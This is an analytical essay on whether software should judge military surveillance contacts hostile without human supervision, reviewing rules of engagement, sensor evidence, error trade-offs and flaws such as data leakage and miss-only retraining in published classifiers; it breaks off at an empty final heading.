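# Automated threat classification in military surveillance: should machines judge hostility without human supervision?

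## What it means to judge a contact hostile

Military surveillance is the watch that armed forces keep over an area of sea, sky or coast, using radar, cameras, radio receivers and human lookouts. A warship in a busy strait may have tankers, ferries, fishing boats, airliners and foreign patrol aircraft within range of its sensors, almost all of them on ordinary business. Each is a contact, which means an aircraft, vessel or other object that sensors have detected and somebody has to identify. To judge a contact hostile is to decide that it is attacking or about to attack. Officers have long made this judgement with help from computers, which track contacts and can rate how dangerous each one looks. People disagree about whether software should make the judgement by itself, and the answer depends a good deal on what the judgement involves.

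### From detection to response

Suppose that a small boat leaves a harbour at dawn and heads towards a frigate at anchor. Detection happens when the boat first appears as a radar echo. As more echoes follow, the frigate's computer joins them into a track, the record of the boat's positions over time, and uses it to calculate speed and course. The next step is identification, when a lookout with binoculars sees an open wooden boat with nets and three people in it. Judging hostility means judging what those three people intend to do, which the lookout cannot see. The captain then decides whether to do nothing, call the boat by radio, fire a warning shot or sink it.

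Air defence follows much the same order. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations*, a unit that detects a track identifies it, labels it, and sends the label to other units as fast as it can. Commanders and their systems then evaluate the threat and designate a weapon "if required".

Identification, hostility judgement and decision are different things, though people in a hurry easily confuse them. In 2000 attackers brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden. Auslander, Gupta and Aha (2012), in *Maritime Threat Detection Using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, cite that bombing to show why navies need to detect attacks by small vessels. Anyone could see that it was a small boat, but that did not show whether it was hostile. Conversely, a radar operator may correctly identify a fighter jet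 as the warplane of an unfriendly state when it is only passing, as it is entitled to do over international waters.

A wrong identification can also lead to a wrong judgement of hostility. In February 2012, Italian marines guarding the merchant ship Enrica Lexie off the Indian coast mistook a fishing boat for a pirate vessel, opened fire and killed two fishermen. Khurana (2016), in *A void and a challenge*, asks whether the ship first took evasive measures and fired warning shots.

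Correctly judging a contact hostile does not settle whether to act against it. In May 2011 the American frigate Stephen W. Groves met a Taiwanese fishing vessel that pirates seemed to be using as a mother ship, a floating base for their attack boats. According to Khurana, the frigate gave verbal warnings, fired ahead of the bow and then fired to disable the vessel. The pirates shot back with rifles before surrendering. The Americans had judged the vessel correctly, but its Taiwanese captain died in the crossfire.

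### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement are directives from a government and its commanders on when their forces may use force. Most countries keep the rules for real operations secret, but some general texts are public. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, gives the unclassified definitions from the standing US rules. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. A hostile act also includes force used to obstruct the mission of US forces, and hostile intent includes the threat of such force.

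A boat whose crew is shooting has committed a hostile act, and there is little left to judge. Hostile intent is harder to determine, mainly because it depends on whether an attack is "imminent", which under the US rules "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Forces decide whether an attack is imminent from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time, and people at any level of command may make that assessment, so a great deal is left to the judgment of the person on the spot.

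Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, wrote model rules that any country can use. The rules divide hostile intent into two conditions, capability and intention, and require a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. A suspected pirate ship met both conditions when the Indian frigate INS Tabar encountered it in the Gulf of Aden in November 2008. According to Khurana, the men on board carried guns and rocket launchers, which showed capability. When the frigate ordered them to stop, they threatened to blow it up if it came closer, which showed intention. Then they opened fire. Captains seldom have such clear evidence. Cole and colleagues list signs that may point to hostile intent, such as aiming weapons, flying an attack profile or closing to the range at which a weapon could be released, but state that no checklist can settle the matter.

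The two texts differ on what forces may do once they judge a contact hostile. Under the US rules, forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they are not required to. Cole and colleagues allow force in self-defence only when peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist or would not be enough.

In war, a government can declare an enemy force hostile. The government's units may then attack members of that force without waiting for threatening behaviour, unless those members are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift from conduct to status. Judging such contacts hostile is nearly all a matter of identification. A machine is much better suited to identifying an enemy bomber than to judging what its pilot intends, so an argument for automating identification does not carry over to judgments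 of intent.

The second question comes up often, even in what most people would call war zones. Gaston (2017) writes that international soldiers who fired in Afghanistan typically drew their authority from self-defence or the rules on hostile acts and hostile intent. Khurana argues that intent at sea is hardest to read when the other side is not a state's navy. With pirates or militants, the only usable sign may be how they respond to questions, warnings and manoeuvres.

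### The evidence, and who controls it

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence at sea. The studies found 18 kinds of evidence, of which a participant typically used between six and thirteen for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order: the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a civil air route, and its radar signature. Of these, a track and a good map can supply only origin, altitude and distance from an air route, so a system that judged hostility from movement alone would lack the other three.

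The participants began with a guess at the type of aircraft, say an airliner, and checked whether the data fitted it, rather than simply adding up these signs. The more the aircraft behaved like an airliner, the lower the threat they assigned. Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that participants gave up their first guess when something did not fit; they made the conflicting fact part of it. How an aircraft is identified therefore influences whether it is judged hostile, and this can make the judgement better or worse.

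Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct military code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or missing. Ships have a counterpart, the automatic identification system (AIS), through which a ship broadcasts its own name, type and position by radio without being queried. Large ships carry AIS, but as Auslander and colleagues point out, small boats, the ones that worry a harbour guard, do not.

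For boats, much of the evidence is movement. One standard measure is the closest point of approach, which is how near two vessels will come to each other, and when, if both hold their course and speed. *Early Classification of Intent for Maritime Domains Using Multinomial Hidden Markov Models* (Carlson, Navalta and colleagues, 2021) describes three hostile patterns that such measures might reveal. In ramming, a boat approaches a ship very fast from the side. In blocking, it gets ahead of the ship and slows down. In herding, it draws close alongside and stays there to push the ship towards a place it did not mean to go.

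The person under suspicion controls a good part of all this.

| Evidence | What it can show | How an attacker can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, course, closest approach | Whether the contact is coming, and how soon | Approach slowly, or along a normal traffic lane |
| Altitude and air route | Whether an aircraft flies as an airliner would | Fly at an airliner's height on its route |
| Origin | The port or airfield the contact left | Start from a civilian harbour or a shared airfield |
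| IFF | A friendly or civil code | Switch the transponder off or send a civil code |
| AIS | Name, type and position of a ship | Switch it off or broadcast false details |
| Radio replies | A stated identity and purpose | Lie or keep silent |
| Appearance | Visible weapons, markings, behaviour on deck | Hide the weapons and use an ordinary boat |
| Radar emissions | The kind of radar aboard | Keep the radar off |
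| Intelligence | Warning of a planned attack | Keep the plan secret or plant a false one |

Some signs of intent are harder to fake than others. A boat that means to ram, for example, must eventually close the distance. When time allows, Cole and colleagues recommend prompting the contact to reveal more by questioning it, warning it, using lights or noise, or changing the ship's own course and speed to see whether the contact keeps up its attack profile. A fishing boat is unlikely to follow three turns in a row. But an innocent crew may have no radio or may not understand the language of the warning, so its silence can look just like an attacker's. The tests also carry some danger because they can look hostile themselves. The handbook lists lighting up the other side with radar as a sign of hostile intent, yet it includes the use of fire-control radar, which aims weapons, among the ways to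 test for that intent.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a harmless contact that a person or program has labelled hostile, and a miss is a hostile contact labelled harmless. The US Navy made both errors within about a year. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi aircraft as a threat before its missiles struck. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that its crew took for an attacker. Liebhaber and Feher cite the two errors together as the reason better decision aids became a priority for the fleet.

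Software that rates contacts gives each one a hostility score, an estimate of how likely it is to attack. *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (Biswas and Nene, 2015) defines hostility as that probability. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a contact is labelled hostile. Lowering the threshold usually means missing fewer attackers but labelling more fishermen as hostile, and raising it does the reverse.

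The perimeter alarms that Auslander and colleagues describe work the same way, but use distance instead of a score. Software draws a line around a ship or shore and alerts the watch when a boat crosses it. Moving the line outwards gives the watch more time, but more innocent boats then set off the alarm. Better evidence can reduce missed threats and false alarms at the same time, which changing the threshold cannot do.

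The reliability of a hostile label also depends on the base rate, the share of all contacts that really are hostile. In most waters in peacetime, that share is tiny. A guard may rarely mistake a harmless boat for an attacker, but harmless boats so outnumber attackers that most of the boats the guard labels hostile will still be harmless. In a war, or in an exercise where many of the boats attack, far more of the same guard's hostile labels would be correct. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how common attackers were in the test.

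The harm done by wrongly labeling a contact hostile depends on the response. A sailor who picks up binoculars to check the contact loses a minute of attention, but a missile fired at it may kill everyone aboard.

### Approval, supervision, or no human role

A person and a machine can divide the work in three basic ways. With human approval, nothing happens until a person consents, which many writers call "in the loop". With human supervision, a person watches the machine's judgements and can overrule them; this is usually called "on the loop" when the system acts unless somebody stops it. With no human role, the machine's output takes effect and nobody can correct it in time.

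These arrangements can differ from one step to the next, which the phrase "autonomous system" tends to hide. A perimeter alarm labels boats without human review, but only alerts the watch. The program that Liebhaber and Feher describe goes further by calculating a threat rating for every aircraft, but that rating was also meant for a person to read. The program's ratings broadly followed those of 17 experienced people, though this doesn't show that those people were right. Air defence officers preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to a numerical rating, because they thought a number suggested more precision than the judgement has.

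A machine can label a contact hostile without being allowed to fire on it. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the power to order an attack, called engagement authority, is separate, and commanders keep or delegate it. The response to a hostile label can also stop short of an attack. Auslander and colleagues, for example, envision unmanned boats that would detect a threatening vessel and move to block its path. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves raise further legal questions, but the hostility judgement comes before any use of a weapon and can be wrong even when no weapon is involved.

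A hostile label can do harm even when a person decides whether to fire. It quickly reaches people who have not seen the evidence behind it, and their approval is a weak safeguard if they know little about the contact. Navies have faced this problem without automated classification. Khurana reports that under the rules for a multinational anti-piracy force off Somalia, a warship needed one senior officer's approval to approach a suspect boat and another's to fire warning shots. Khurana doubts that either officer would always have had enough information to tell whether the people in the boat were pirates. An officer asked to approve fire on the basis of a red symbol on a screen is in much the same position.

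### The dispute

Those who want the machine to judge alone argue that people are unreliable because crews are tired, frightened and busy. Carlson and colleagues warn that some threats are likely to go unnoticed in crowded waters. Biswas and Nene add that stress can make human misjudgement fatal, and they call human supervision itself "extremely prone to error". On this view, a human supervisor would bring human error back into a steadier system, and supervision takes seconds that the crew may not have during a fast attack. Opponents reply that a machine without fear can still be wrong, and that it would repeat the same error on every ship that carries it. An attacker can fake the evidence it uses, and an innocent crew may fail to provide the evidence that would clear them. Because almost nobody in these waters is hostile, most of the contacts it labels hostile may be harmless. When a wrong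 label gets people killed, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, and if the dead are another country's sailors, that country may shoot back.

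## The proposal to compute hostility from movement without human supervision

The clearest case for letting a machine judge hostility alone comes from two papers by Biswas, of the University of Allahabad, and Nene, of India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. The first, from 2014, reviews two existing methods and sketches a third. The second, which they presented at an engineering conference in Solan, India, that December and put online in January 2015, turns the sketch into a working program and tests it in a simulation. The technology is long out of date. *Evaluating Neural Networks for Early Maritime Threat Detection* (Tella, Tiriveedhi and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses larger networks to classify a boat's whole path. Biswas and Nene's argument is still relevant, though, because it would apply to any program that judged hostility well enough.

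### From human error to full automation

Biswas and Nene do not number their premises, but their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Recognising hostile contacts correctly saves lives.
2. People who supervise such systems are "extremely prone to error", and under stress their errors can kill.
3. The way a contact moves reveals whether it is hostile.
4. Software that learns from experience can read those movements reliably.
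5. Therefore software should judge hostility without human supervision.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second has some support, since the crew of the Stark took a hostile aircraft for a harmless one, and the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake. But we can't infer from two disasters how often crews go wrong, or whether a program would have done better with the same information. The third premise is only partly true, because a track, even with a good map, leaves out three of the six signs that mattered most in Liebhaber and Feher's studies.

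Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A person who makes many mistakes alone may still catch some of the machine's if the two tend to make mistakes in different cases. The argument also needs the premise that a supervisor would introduce more labeling errors than they would correct.

Simple arithmetic shows how that premise could be true. Suppose that a program labels 1,000 contacts and gets 50 wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the errors corrects 25 labels. If the same supervisor also overrules 25 of the 950 correct labels (2.6%), the total returns to 50 errors. A more accurate program leaves the supervisor fewer errors to catch and more correct labels to overrule. So a very good program might well perform better without a mediocre supervisor, at least if all errors are equally serious. But whether this holds for a given program and crew has to be measured,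 and the phrase "extremely prone to error" gives no error rate.

### An operator with a search tool

Biswas and Nene compare their method with two others. In the first, an operator uses software to search the traffic but makes the judgement himself or herself. *Surveillance Technology Can Help Identify Hostile Vessels* (Jean, 2010) described such a system, which the American arms company Lockheed Martin was developing. Sailors at a control centre in Italy had to find suspicious ships among tens of thousands of harmless tracks in the Mediterranean. The software gave them templates for features such as abnormal speed, direction of movement or closeness to another vessel. An operator set the limits, and a small program called an agent searched the data for ships that broke them.

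In a demonstration on the Delaware River, the programme's manager, Rich Dickinson, opened an agent that looked for ships moving slowly near an airport. In an hour it recorded 26 hits from four ships, including 12 from one ship. A hit means that a ship met a condition somebody had typed in, which is not a judgement that the ship is hostile. The operator still had to look at the ship's track and decide what it meant.

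Dickinson also doubted human vigilance. According to Jean, he said that the agents would not miss the conditions they were looking for, whereas a person might. He shared much of Biswas and Nene's second premise but did not draw their conclusion. He wanted to automate the watching to give people more time for the analysis.

Biswas and Nene object that existing systems of this sort depend on human supervision and cannot learn from experience. The second objection has some merit. A template detects only the behavior its user thought to look for, so an attacker who keeps to a normal speed and course will not trigger it.

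### A score for winding paths

The other method goes further and calculates a probability. *Detection of hostile intent from movement patterns* is Stevens Institute of Technology's US patent on the method, which Jeffrey Nickerson and Toshihiko Matsuka invented. It was granted in 2012, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work. The patent defines the probability of hostility as the chance that a suspect will attack, abduct, sabotage or steal the target or something inside it, so hostility here covers more than armed attack. The inventors suggest that shopkeepers could use the method against shoplifters.

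The computer first draws a zone around whatever needs protection, say a pier. When a boat enters the zone, the computer measures its distance to the pier and to every other possible destination in the zone. It divides the first distance by each of the others and keeps the largest result. If that is below 1, the boat is closer to the pier than to any other destination. In the inventors' worked example, the suspect is 292 metres from the target and 515 and 353 metres from two other destinations. The ratios are 0.57 and 0.82, so the computer keeps 0.82.

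The next measure is the movement inefficiency index, the length of the boat's path divided by the straight-line distance between the path's ends. A boat that sails 6 miles and ends up 4 miles from where it started has an index of 1.5. The computer draws a circle around the boat's present position and starts the path where the boat entered the circle. Small circles detect sudden swerves and large ones detect long detours, so the computer can try several and use the highest index.

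It then looks up the probability in a table. The inventors give this example, with figures that are to come from experiments on people:

| Movement inefficiency index | Target nearer than any other destination | Another destination nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Below 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row of the table, a boat that heads straight for the pier has an index close to 1 and a 1% probability of hostility, even if it is packed with explosives and its crew has decided to rush the target. In the top row, a harmless boat can get a very high probability. A yacht cannot sail directly into the wind, so it zigzags, and if it keeps at 45 degrees to the wind it covers about 1.41 miles for every mile it gains upwind. Its index is just above 1.4, which gives it at least a 98% probability of hostility.

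These odd results probably come from the kind of experiment behind the method. In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, which the patent cites, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006) gave 25 graduate students sheets of paper showing a starting point, a target and two decoys. The students drew the route they would normally take on some sheets, and on others a route to the target that didn't give away which one it was. The normal routes were mostly straight lines, while the deceptive ones wandered and tended to head away from the target at first. One student described pretending to attack a decoy and swerving at the last minute.

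The drawings separate people who are hiding their destination from people who are not. That is useful against a careful saboteur, but many attackers don't hide where they are going, and innocent boats often wander. Jian and colleagues acknowledged that some of their students behaved in ways that looked blatantly suspicious, and they thought people with more training might be harder to catch. The experiment involved no boats, wind or current.

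The 0.99 also depends on the proportion of attackers in the sample. The inventors describe numbering 100 students and assigning the even numbers to the harmless group, so half the students are attackers. Suppose 99 of every 100 winding paths in such an experiment belong to attackers. In a harbour where one boat in 1,000 is hostile and everyone moves as the students did, the odds that a boat on a winding path is hostile are 99 × 1/999, or roughly 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%. A ship's computer that displayed 0.99 would overstate the probability elevenfold.

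These problems matter less if a person reads the score and then investigates. The inventors describe a decision aid that reports a probability to its user, and Stevens Institute of Technology's summary of the patent suggests that the score could help select suspects for interrogation. A yachtsman interrogated by mistake could survive the error. Biswas and Nene, however, wanted the system to work without a human user.

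### A network with ten inputs

Their own proposal is an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples how to turn one set of numbers into another. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to write a rule about winding paths or abnormal speeds, because the weights come to reflect regularities in the examples.

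Biswas and Nene's network has two layers of these units. It takes the two coordinates of each object on a radar screen as inputs and outputs one hostility score per object. They tested it with five objects, so it had ten inputs and five outputs.

This design requires the objects to be listed in some order. If a fishing boat is object 1 and a ferry is object 2, swapping them changes the inputs although nothing has changed at sea. The network might then learn that whatever comes first in the list is dangerous. To prevent this, Biswas and Nene add every possible reordering of each scene to the data. Five objects can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so each scene becomes 120 rows. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) surveys a neater solution, which is to use networks whose results don't depend on the order of the objects.

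The training examples came from a single dataset of 494 entries, produced by a simulated radar. Biswas and Nene report randomly assigning 70% of the data to training the network, 20% to checking it during training and 10% to the final test. The network made no errors on the final test, and they concluded that the method "has the potential to be applied in real world tactical scenarios".

### What the perfect score measured

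A test on separate data can show how a program will perform on new scenes only if the test scenes are new to it, and in this case there is reason to doubt that they are.

Including every reordering turns the 494 entries into 494 × 120 = 59,280 rows. (The 494 must be the number before reordering, because the number afterwards would be a multiple of 120.) Biswas and Nene describe the random division after the reordering, which implies that they reordered first and divided afterwards, although they don't say so. If they did, nearly every test scene was also in the training data in a different order. Each row has 119 others that show the same five objects in the same five places. With 70% of all rows going into training, about 83 of those 119 would be there on average, and the chance that none were is negligible.

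Statisticians call this leakage. Lones's guide for researchers, *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), warns against multiplying the data before setting the test share aside, because the test samples may then be "mostly variants of the training samples". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists duplicates across training and test data as one of several forms of the error. The error is common. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields.

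There is a close parallel in medicine. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) examined studies that tried to predict premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. All the studies used the same public collection of 300 recordings, only 38 of them from premature births. The studies had passed review at good journals, and many reported near-perfect predictions, although doctors still found premature birth very hard to predict. Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that eleven of the studies had added artificial recordings to the smaller group before dividing the data into training and test sets, which put near-copies of the same recording in both. They rebuilt all eleven, compared the results of adding artificial recordings before and after the division, and concluded that the near-perfect scores were due to this mistake.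 The best single measurements from the recordings were only modestly better than guessing.

The comparison is not exact. A simple network receives a reordered scene as a different list of numbers, so it cannot rely on recall and must have learned that order is irrelevant. But the only purpose of the reordering was to teach it this, and the test would be very easy for a network that had learned it.

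If the division did come first, the test share held about 49 original scenes, all new to the network. Making no errors on them is a good result, but the sample is small. A program that got one scene in 17 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test without a mistake. The scenes also all came from one simulation, and the people who set it up decided which objects were hostile. Lones makes the general point that a model that does very well on one dataset may not do well on another, and data from a real harbour would be another dataset.

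The method also has a more basic problem, which dividing the data differently would not fix. Biswas and Nene's title refers to identifying hostile intent by "movement pattern analysis", but the network's inputs are only the positions of five objects at one instant, without their speed, course or earlier path. If a motorboat is 500 metres from a frigate and closing fast, and later passes through the same place on its way home while the other four objects haven't moved, the ten inputs are identical both times, and so are the five scores. The network can learn that certain places or arrangements of vessels are dangerous, but it cannot tell an approach from a departure. In this respect it is worse than the Stevens patent, which has its own faults but does measure a path.

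Biswas and Nene also never asked human operators to judge the 494 scenes, although the argument for removing the supervisor depends on comparing human and machine. The operators might have made dozens of mistakes or none. Such an experiment is feasible. Smith, Wickens and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements*, later tested how well people infer intentions from the movements of other vessels. Without a human result for comparison, even a valid perfect score would support premise 4 but not the unstated premise about supervisors.

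### Learning only from missed attacks

Biswas and Nene criticised earlier systems mainly for relying on humans and for being unable to learn from experience. Their own system retrains only when a contact it labelled harmless turns out to be an attacker, so that it will recognise similar cases in future. They describe no retraining after false alarms.

Nobody ran the system for months or years, so we can only infer the long-term effect of this. Its scores would probably rise over time, because the only corrections it receives are for scoring a contact too low.

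If one boat in 1,000 in a corner of a harbour is hostile, and the original training data include 20 harmless examples from there, the network gives boats in that corner a score near zero. Each time an attacker gets through, the system adds one hostile example to its data, but it adds nothing for the 999 harmless boats that passed. After 20 missed attacks, the data contain 20 hostile and 20 harmless examples, so a network that fits them well will give every boat in the corner a score of about 0.5, although the true probability that a boat is hostile is still 0.001. If the threshold is just below 0.5, the system now labels all of them hostile and is wrong about 999 in every 1,000.

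Most navies would have intervened long before missing twenty attacks in one corner, but far fewer are enough where the original data are sparse. If there is only one harmless example at the start, one missed attack brings the score to 0.5.

A missed attack is often worse than a false alarm, but this should be accounted for in the threshold, which a commander can set low in dangerous waters and raise again afterwards. Retraining on misses alone instead changes the scores themselves, so that a 0.5 no longer means an even chance of attack and the commander can't know what chance it does represent.

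An engineer could easily fix part of the problem by adding the boats that passed peacefully to the training data, which would lower the score in the harbour corner again. Contacts that the system has labelled hostile are harder to deal with, because the response to the label often destroys the evidence of whether it was correct. If the ship fires a warning and the boat turns away, the boat may have carried a frightened fisherman or an attacker who changed his mind. If the ship sinks the boat, there may be no survivors to question.

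Researchers have studied this situation in banking. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose starting data contained no example of repayment by a group that made up 15% of applicants. The model rejected everyone in the group and kept doing so through repeated retraining, because rejected applicants produced no repayment data that could correct it.

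More worryingly, a lender that looked only at its own records would have picked the biased model over a better one. Chien and colleagues measured the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guesswork. On the data the lender had collected, the biased model scored 0.811 and a model that had started with representative data scored 0.795. On a fair sample of all applicants, the biased model scored 0.660 and the other model 0.756.

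Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model that receives outcomes for only one of its two labels may never correct itself, even as feedback continues. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining on such data can end arbitrarily far from the stable solution that complete data would produce, even if the model's decisions don't affect how people behave.

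For a ship, the unseen group would be the contacts that the system labels hostile. The parallel is imperfect, because a crew can sometimes find out the truth about a boat, while a bank cannot do the same for an applicant it refused. One remedy that Chien and colleagues tested is to approve some applicants at random and see what happens. At sea, that would mean ignoring some hostile labels at random and letting the boats approach, which no captain would agree to. Another remedy is to tell refused applicants what they could change to get a different answer. A radio call telling a boat to alter course is somewhat similar, although an attacker can also obey it for a while.

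The remaining option is to send somebody to look. A sailor with binoculars who reports nets and three fishermen supplies the correction that the system lacks before anyone fires. Removing the supervisor therefore takes away both a check on each label and the main source of information from which the system could learn that its labels are wrong.

### "Very accurate decisions"

In the first of the two papers, Biswas and Nene credit human intuition with "very accurate decisions", but in the second they describe human supervision as "extremely prone to error". These remarks are hard to reconcile because both concern the same people doing much the same job.

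The two can be reconciled, but not in a way that supports full automation. An experienced officer may plausibly judge well when studying one contact but badly when watching hundreds of dots for eight hours. That is a good reason to let a machine watch and call the officer when something looks wrong, which is what Dickinson's agents were for. Or intuition may be accurate in calm conditions and fail under attack. In that case, the machine should take over when an attack is too fast for anyone to think, but the officer should still judge a slow boat on a quiet morning.

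A third reading fits the paper's description of its method as based on how humans learn from experience. On this reading, the machine is meant to reproduce human intuition without the fatigue and fear. If so, the standard for the network is the judgement of experienced officers at their best, and the way to test it is to give the network and the officers the same contacts and count the mistakes each makes.

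## How well current software separates hostile boats from ordinary traffic

Programs that classify boats have improved a good deal since Biswas and Nene tested their network on the positions of five objects. Newer ones follow a boat's movement over time, and some combine it with pictures from a camera. Programs that learn from examples need examples of hostile boats, but real attacks are rare and few recordings of them are public. Researchers have had to simulate attackers, ask sailors to play them, or find methods that don't need examples of attacks, so a score of 90% or 100% means something different in each case.

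### Simulated attackers

Carlson and colleagues tried to recognise ramming, herding and blocking with hidden Markov models. Such a model describes a process that moves through stages nobody can see, each of which tends to produce certain visible signs. Here the signs are changes from one moment to the next, such as whether the boat is getting closer, speeding up or turning towards the ship. The researchers trained one model for each hostile pattern and one for harmless boats. The most accurate version of their program picks whichever of the four models would be most likely to produce the last 30 observations of a boat.

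All the boats were simulated. The program was trained on 1,104 runs of a simulator at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 276 for each of four kinds of behaviour. It was right about 67% of the time. With settings tuned to each behaviour, it reached 83% for ramming but only 54% for herding. It identified harmless boats correctly at most 74% of the time, and because the other three possible answers were all hostile, it called them hostile at least 26% of the time.

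Carlson and colleagues found it promising that the program gave attackers some hostile label as soon as it had enough observations to give any label. A program that called every boat hostile would have done just as well on that measure. Their method also leans towards hostile labels because it picks the likeliest of four models without allowing for how common each behaviour is. This amounts to assuming that all four behaviours are equally common, and therefore that three boats in four are attacking.

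The University of Nevada, Reno's *Intent Recognition for Naval Domains* lists five US Office of Naval Research grants for this research since 2006, totaling about $3.3 million, and gives the military's reliance on human operators as a reason for the work. The university's researchers have also simulated harder cases, including small craft harassing a destroyer in the Strait of Hormuz and attackers hiding behind other boats.

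Tella and colleagues used neural networks on 300 simulated tracks, in which a boat chased another, followed it or wandered about. Their best networks labelled every test track correctly when given the whole track, and up to 87% when given only the first twelfth. The wandering boat, which represented innocent traffic, moved in one randomly chosen compass direction after another. Real ferries and fishing boats head for a destination, and sometimes a warship is in their way, so telling them from attackers is much harder than telling a randomly moving boat from a pursuer.

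The simulated pursuer also started every run from the same point, and its target always moved east. When Tella and colleagues rotated the tracks, two of their four networks barely reached 70%, though the other two did much better. One explanation they offer is that the weaker networks had learned to rely on things being in their usual positions. If so, a network trained in an east-facing harbour would have trouble in a south-facing one.

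More recent programs use larger networks on a short moving window of observations. *Intent Recognition for Maritime Autonomy* (2022), a project page that also covers work from 2025, reports that such programs separate hostile from harmless boats with about 90% accuracy after watching for 20 seconds, and that they identify the particular behaviour correctly 81–88% of the time. Sayed's *Feature-Aware Deep Learning for Maritime Intent Recognition* (2025) reports about 97% accuracy on seven behaviours from the first part of each track. The models run in a simulator called NavySim, so their hostile examples were probably simulated too. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are misses, which matters a great deal when almost every boat is harmless.

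### Sailors who play the attacker

People can also act out attacks on real water, as British forces did for five days in October 2023 in the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland. About 130 people took part with 13 vessels, which moved in close formation, practised attacks and landed on beaches while more than 50 cameras and other sensors recorded them. The aim, according to the Royal Navy (2023), is for software to distinguish the coordinated behaviour of military personnel in boats from the haphazard behaviour of civilians.

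Coordination is a doubtful sign of hostility, because a lifeboat crew is well drilled and a lone bomber has nobody to coordinate with. A similar problem arose in the trial, where participants in one scenario left their boats in a deliberately chaotic way. The Royal Navy says this was done to collect a wider sample of human movement. The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Trains AI to Detect Hostile Small Craft* (2023) attributes the same sort of behaviour to a badly trained force that could still be dangerous. Somebody has to label a chaotic landing as harmless or hostile in the training data, and they can't tell which it is from the recording.

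A later trial in the same series, at Portland Harbour, collected visual, infrared and radar recordings from ships, vehicles and aircraft. The government's press release of May 2025, *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, describes the resulting systems as designed "to support, not replace, human decision-making". Both British trials were meant to collect data, and neither announcement includes an accuracy figure.

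Auslander and colleagues are still the best source for a figure based on real boats among civilian traffic. They used data from a 2010 US naval exercise in San Diego Bay, in which two unmanned boats escorted a valuable ship through a channel. Two crewed boats attacked the ship from time to time while civilian vessels operated nearby. The researchers divided each boat's track into ten-second steps and labelled each step by hand as attacking, cruising or escaping, based on how the boat seemed to move. They then compared several programs on two 53-minute recordings.

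The best program used weighted rules, such as the rule that a boat that was attacking ten seconds ago is probably still attacking. It caught every attacking step in both recordings. Its attack labels were correct 42% of the time in the first recording, where 3.8% of steps were attacks, but only 11% of the time in the second, where 1.5% of steps were attacks.

Auslander and colleagues suspected that the labels became less reliable in the second recording because attacks were rarer. Their figures suggest that this explains about half of the drop. If the program had mislabelled harmless steps at the same rate in both recordings, roughly 22% of its attack labels in the second would have been correct. But the traffic in the second was different, and the program mislabelled about 12% of the harmless steps, compared with 5.5% in the first. A plain alarm line around the ship had the same weakness,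 but more severely. In the first recording it caught every attack and 38% of its attack labels were correct, so a test on that recording alone would have made it look nearly as good as the best program. In the second it caught only 37% of attacks, and 4% of its attack labels were correct.

Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the US Navy has ordered a system from Applied Intuition that uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. It alerts the people on watch when a vessel is on a potentially dangerous course. That could mean a collision or an attack, so they still have to judge whether the vessel is hostile. The system also records as it works, which should over time give the Navy a large collection of data on ordinary traffic, though with few examples of attackers.

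*BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a demonstration by the British company in which a 14-metre boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and chased it. In a separate run with live ammunition, a human operator identified the threat and approved the attack before the system aimed and fired. The system scored direct hits from about a kilometre away, while a former Royal Marine who aimed the weapon by hand had to come within about 500 metres for similar results. This is good evidence that the machine shoots better than a person from a moving boat. But the published results don't include how many harmless boats were in the area or how many of them the system would have chased, so they give hardly any evidence about whether it can pick the right boat.

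### Comparing how a boat looks with how it moves

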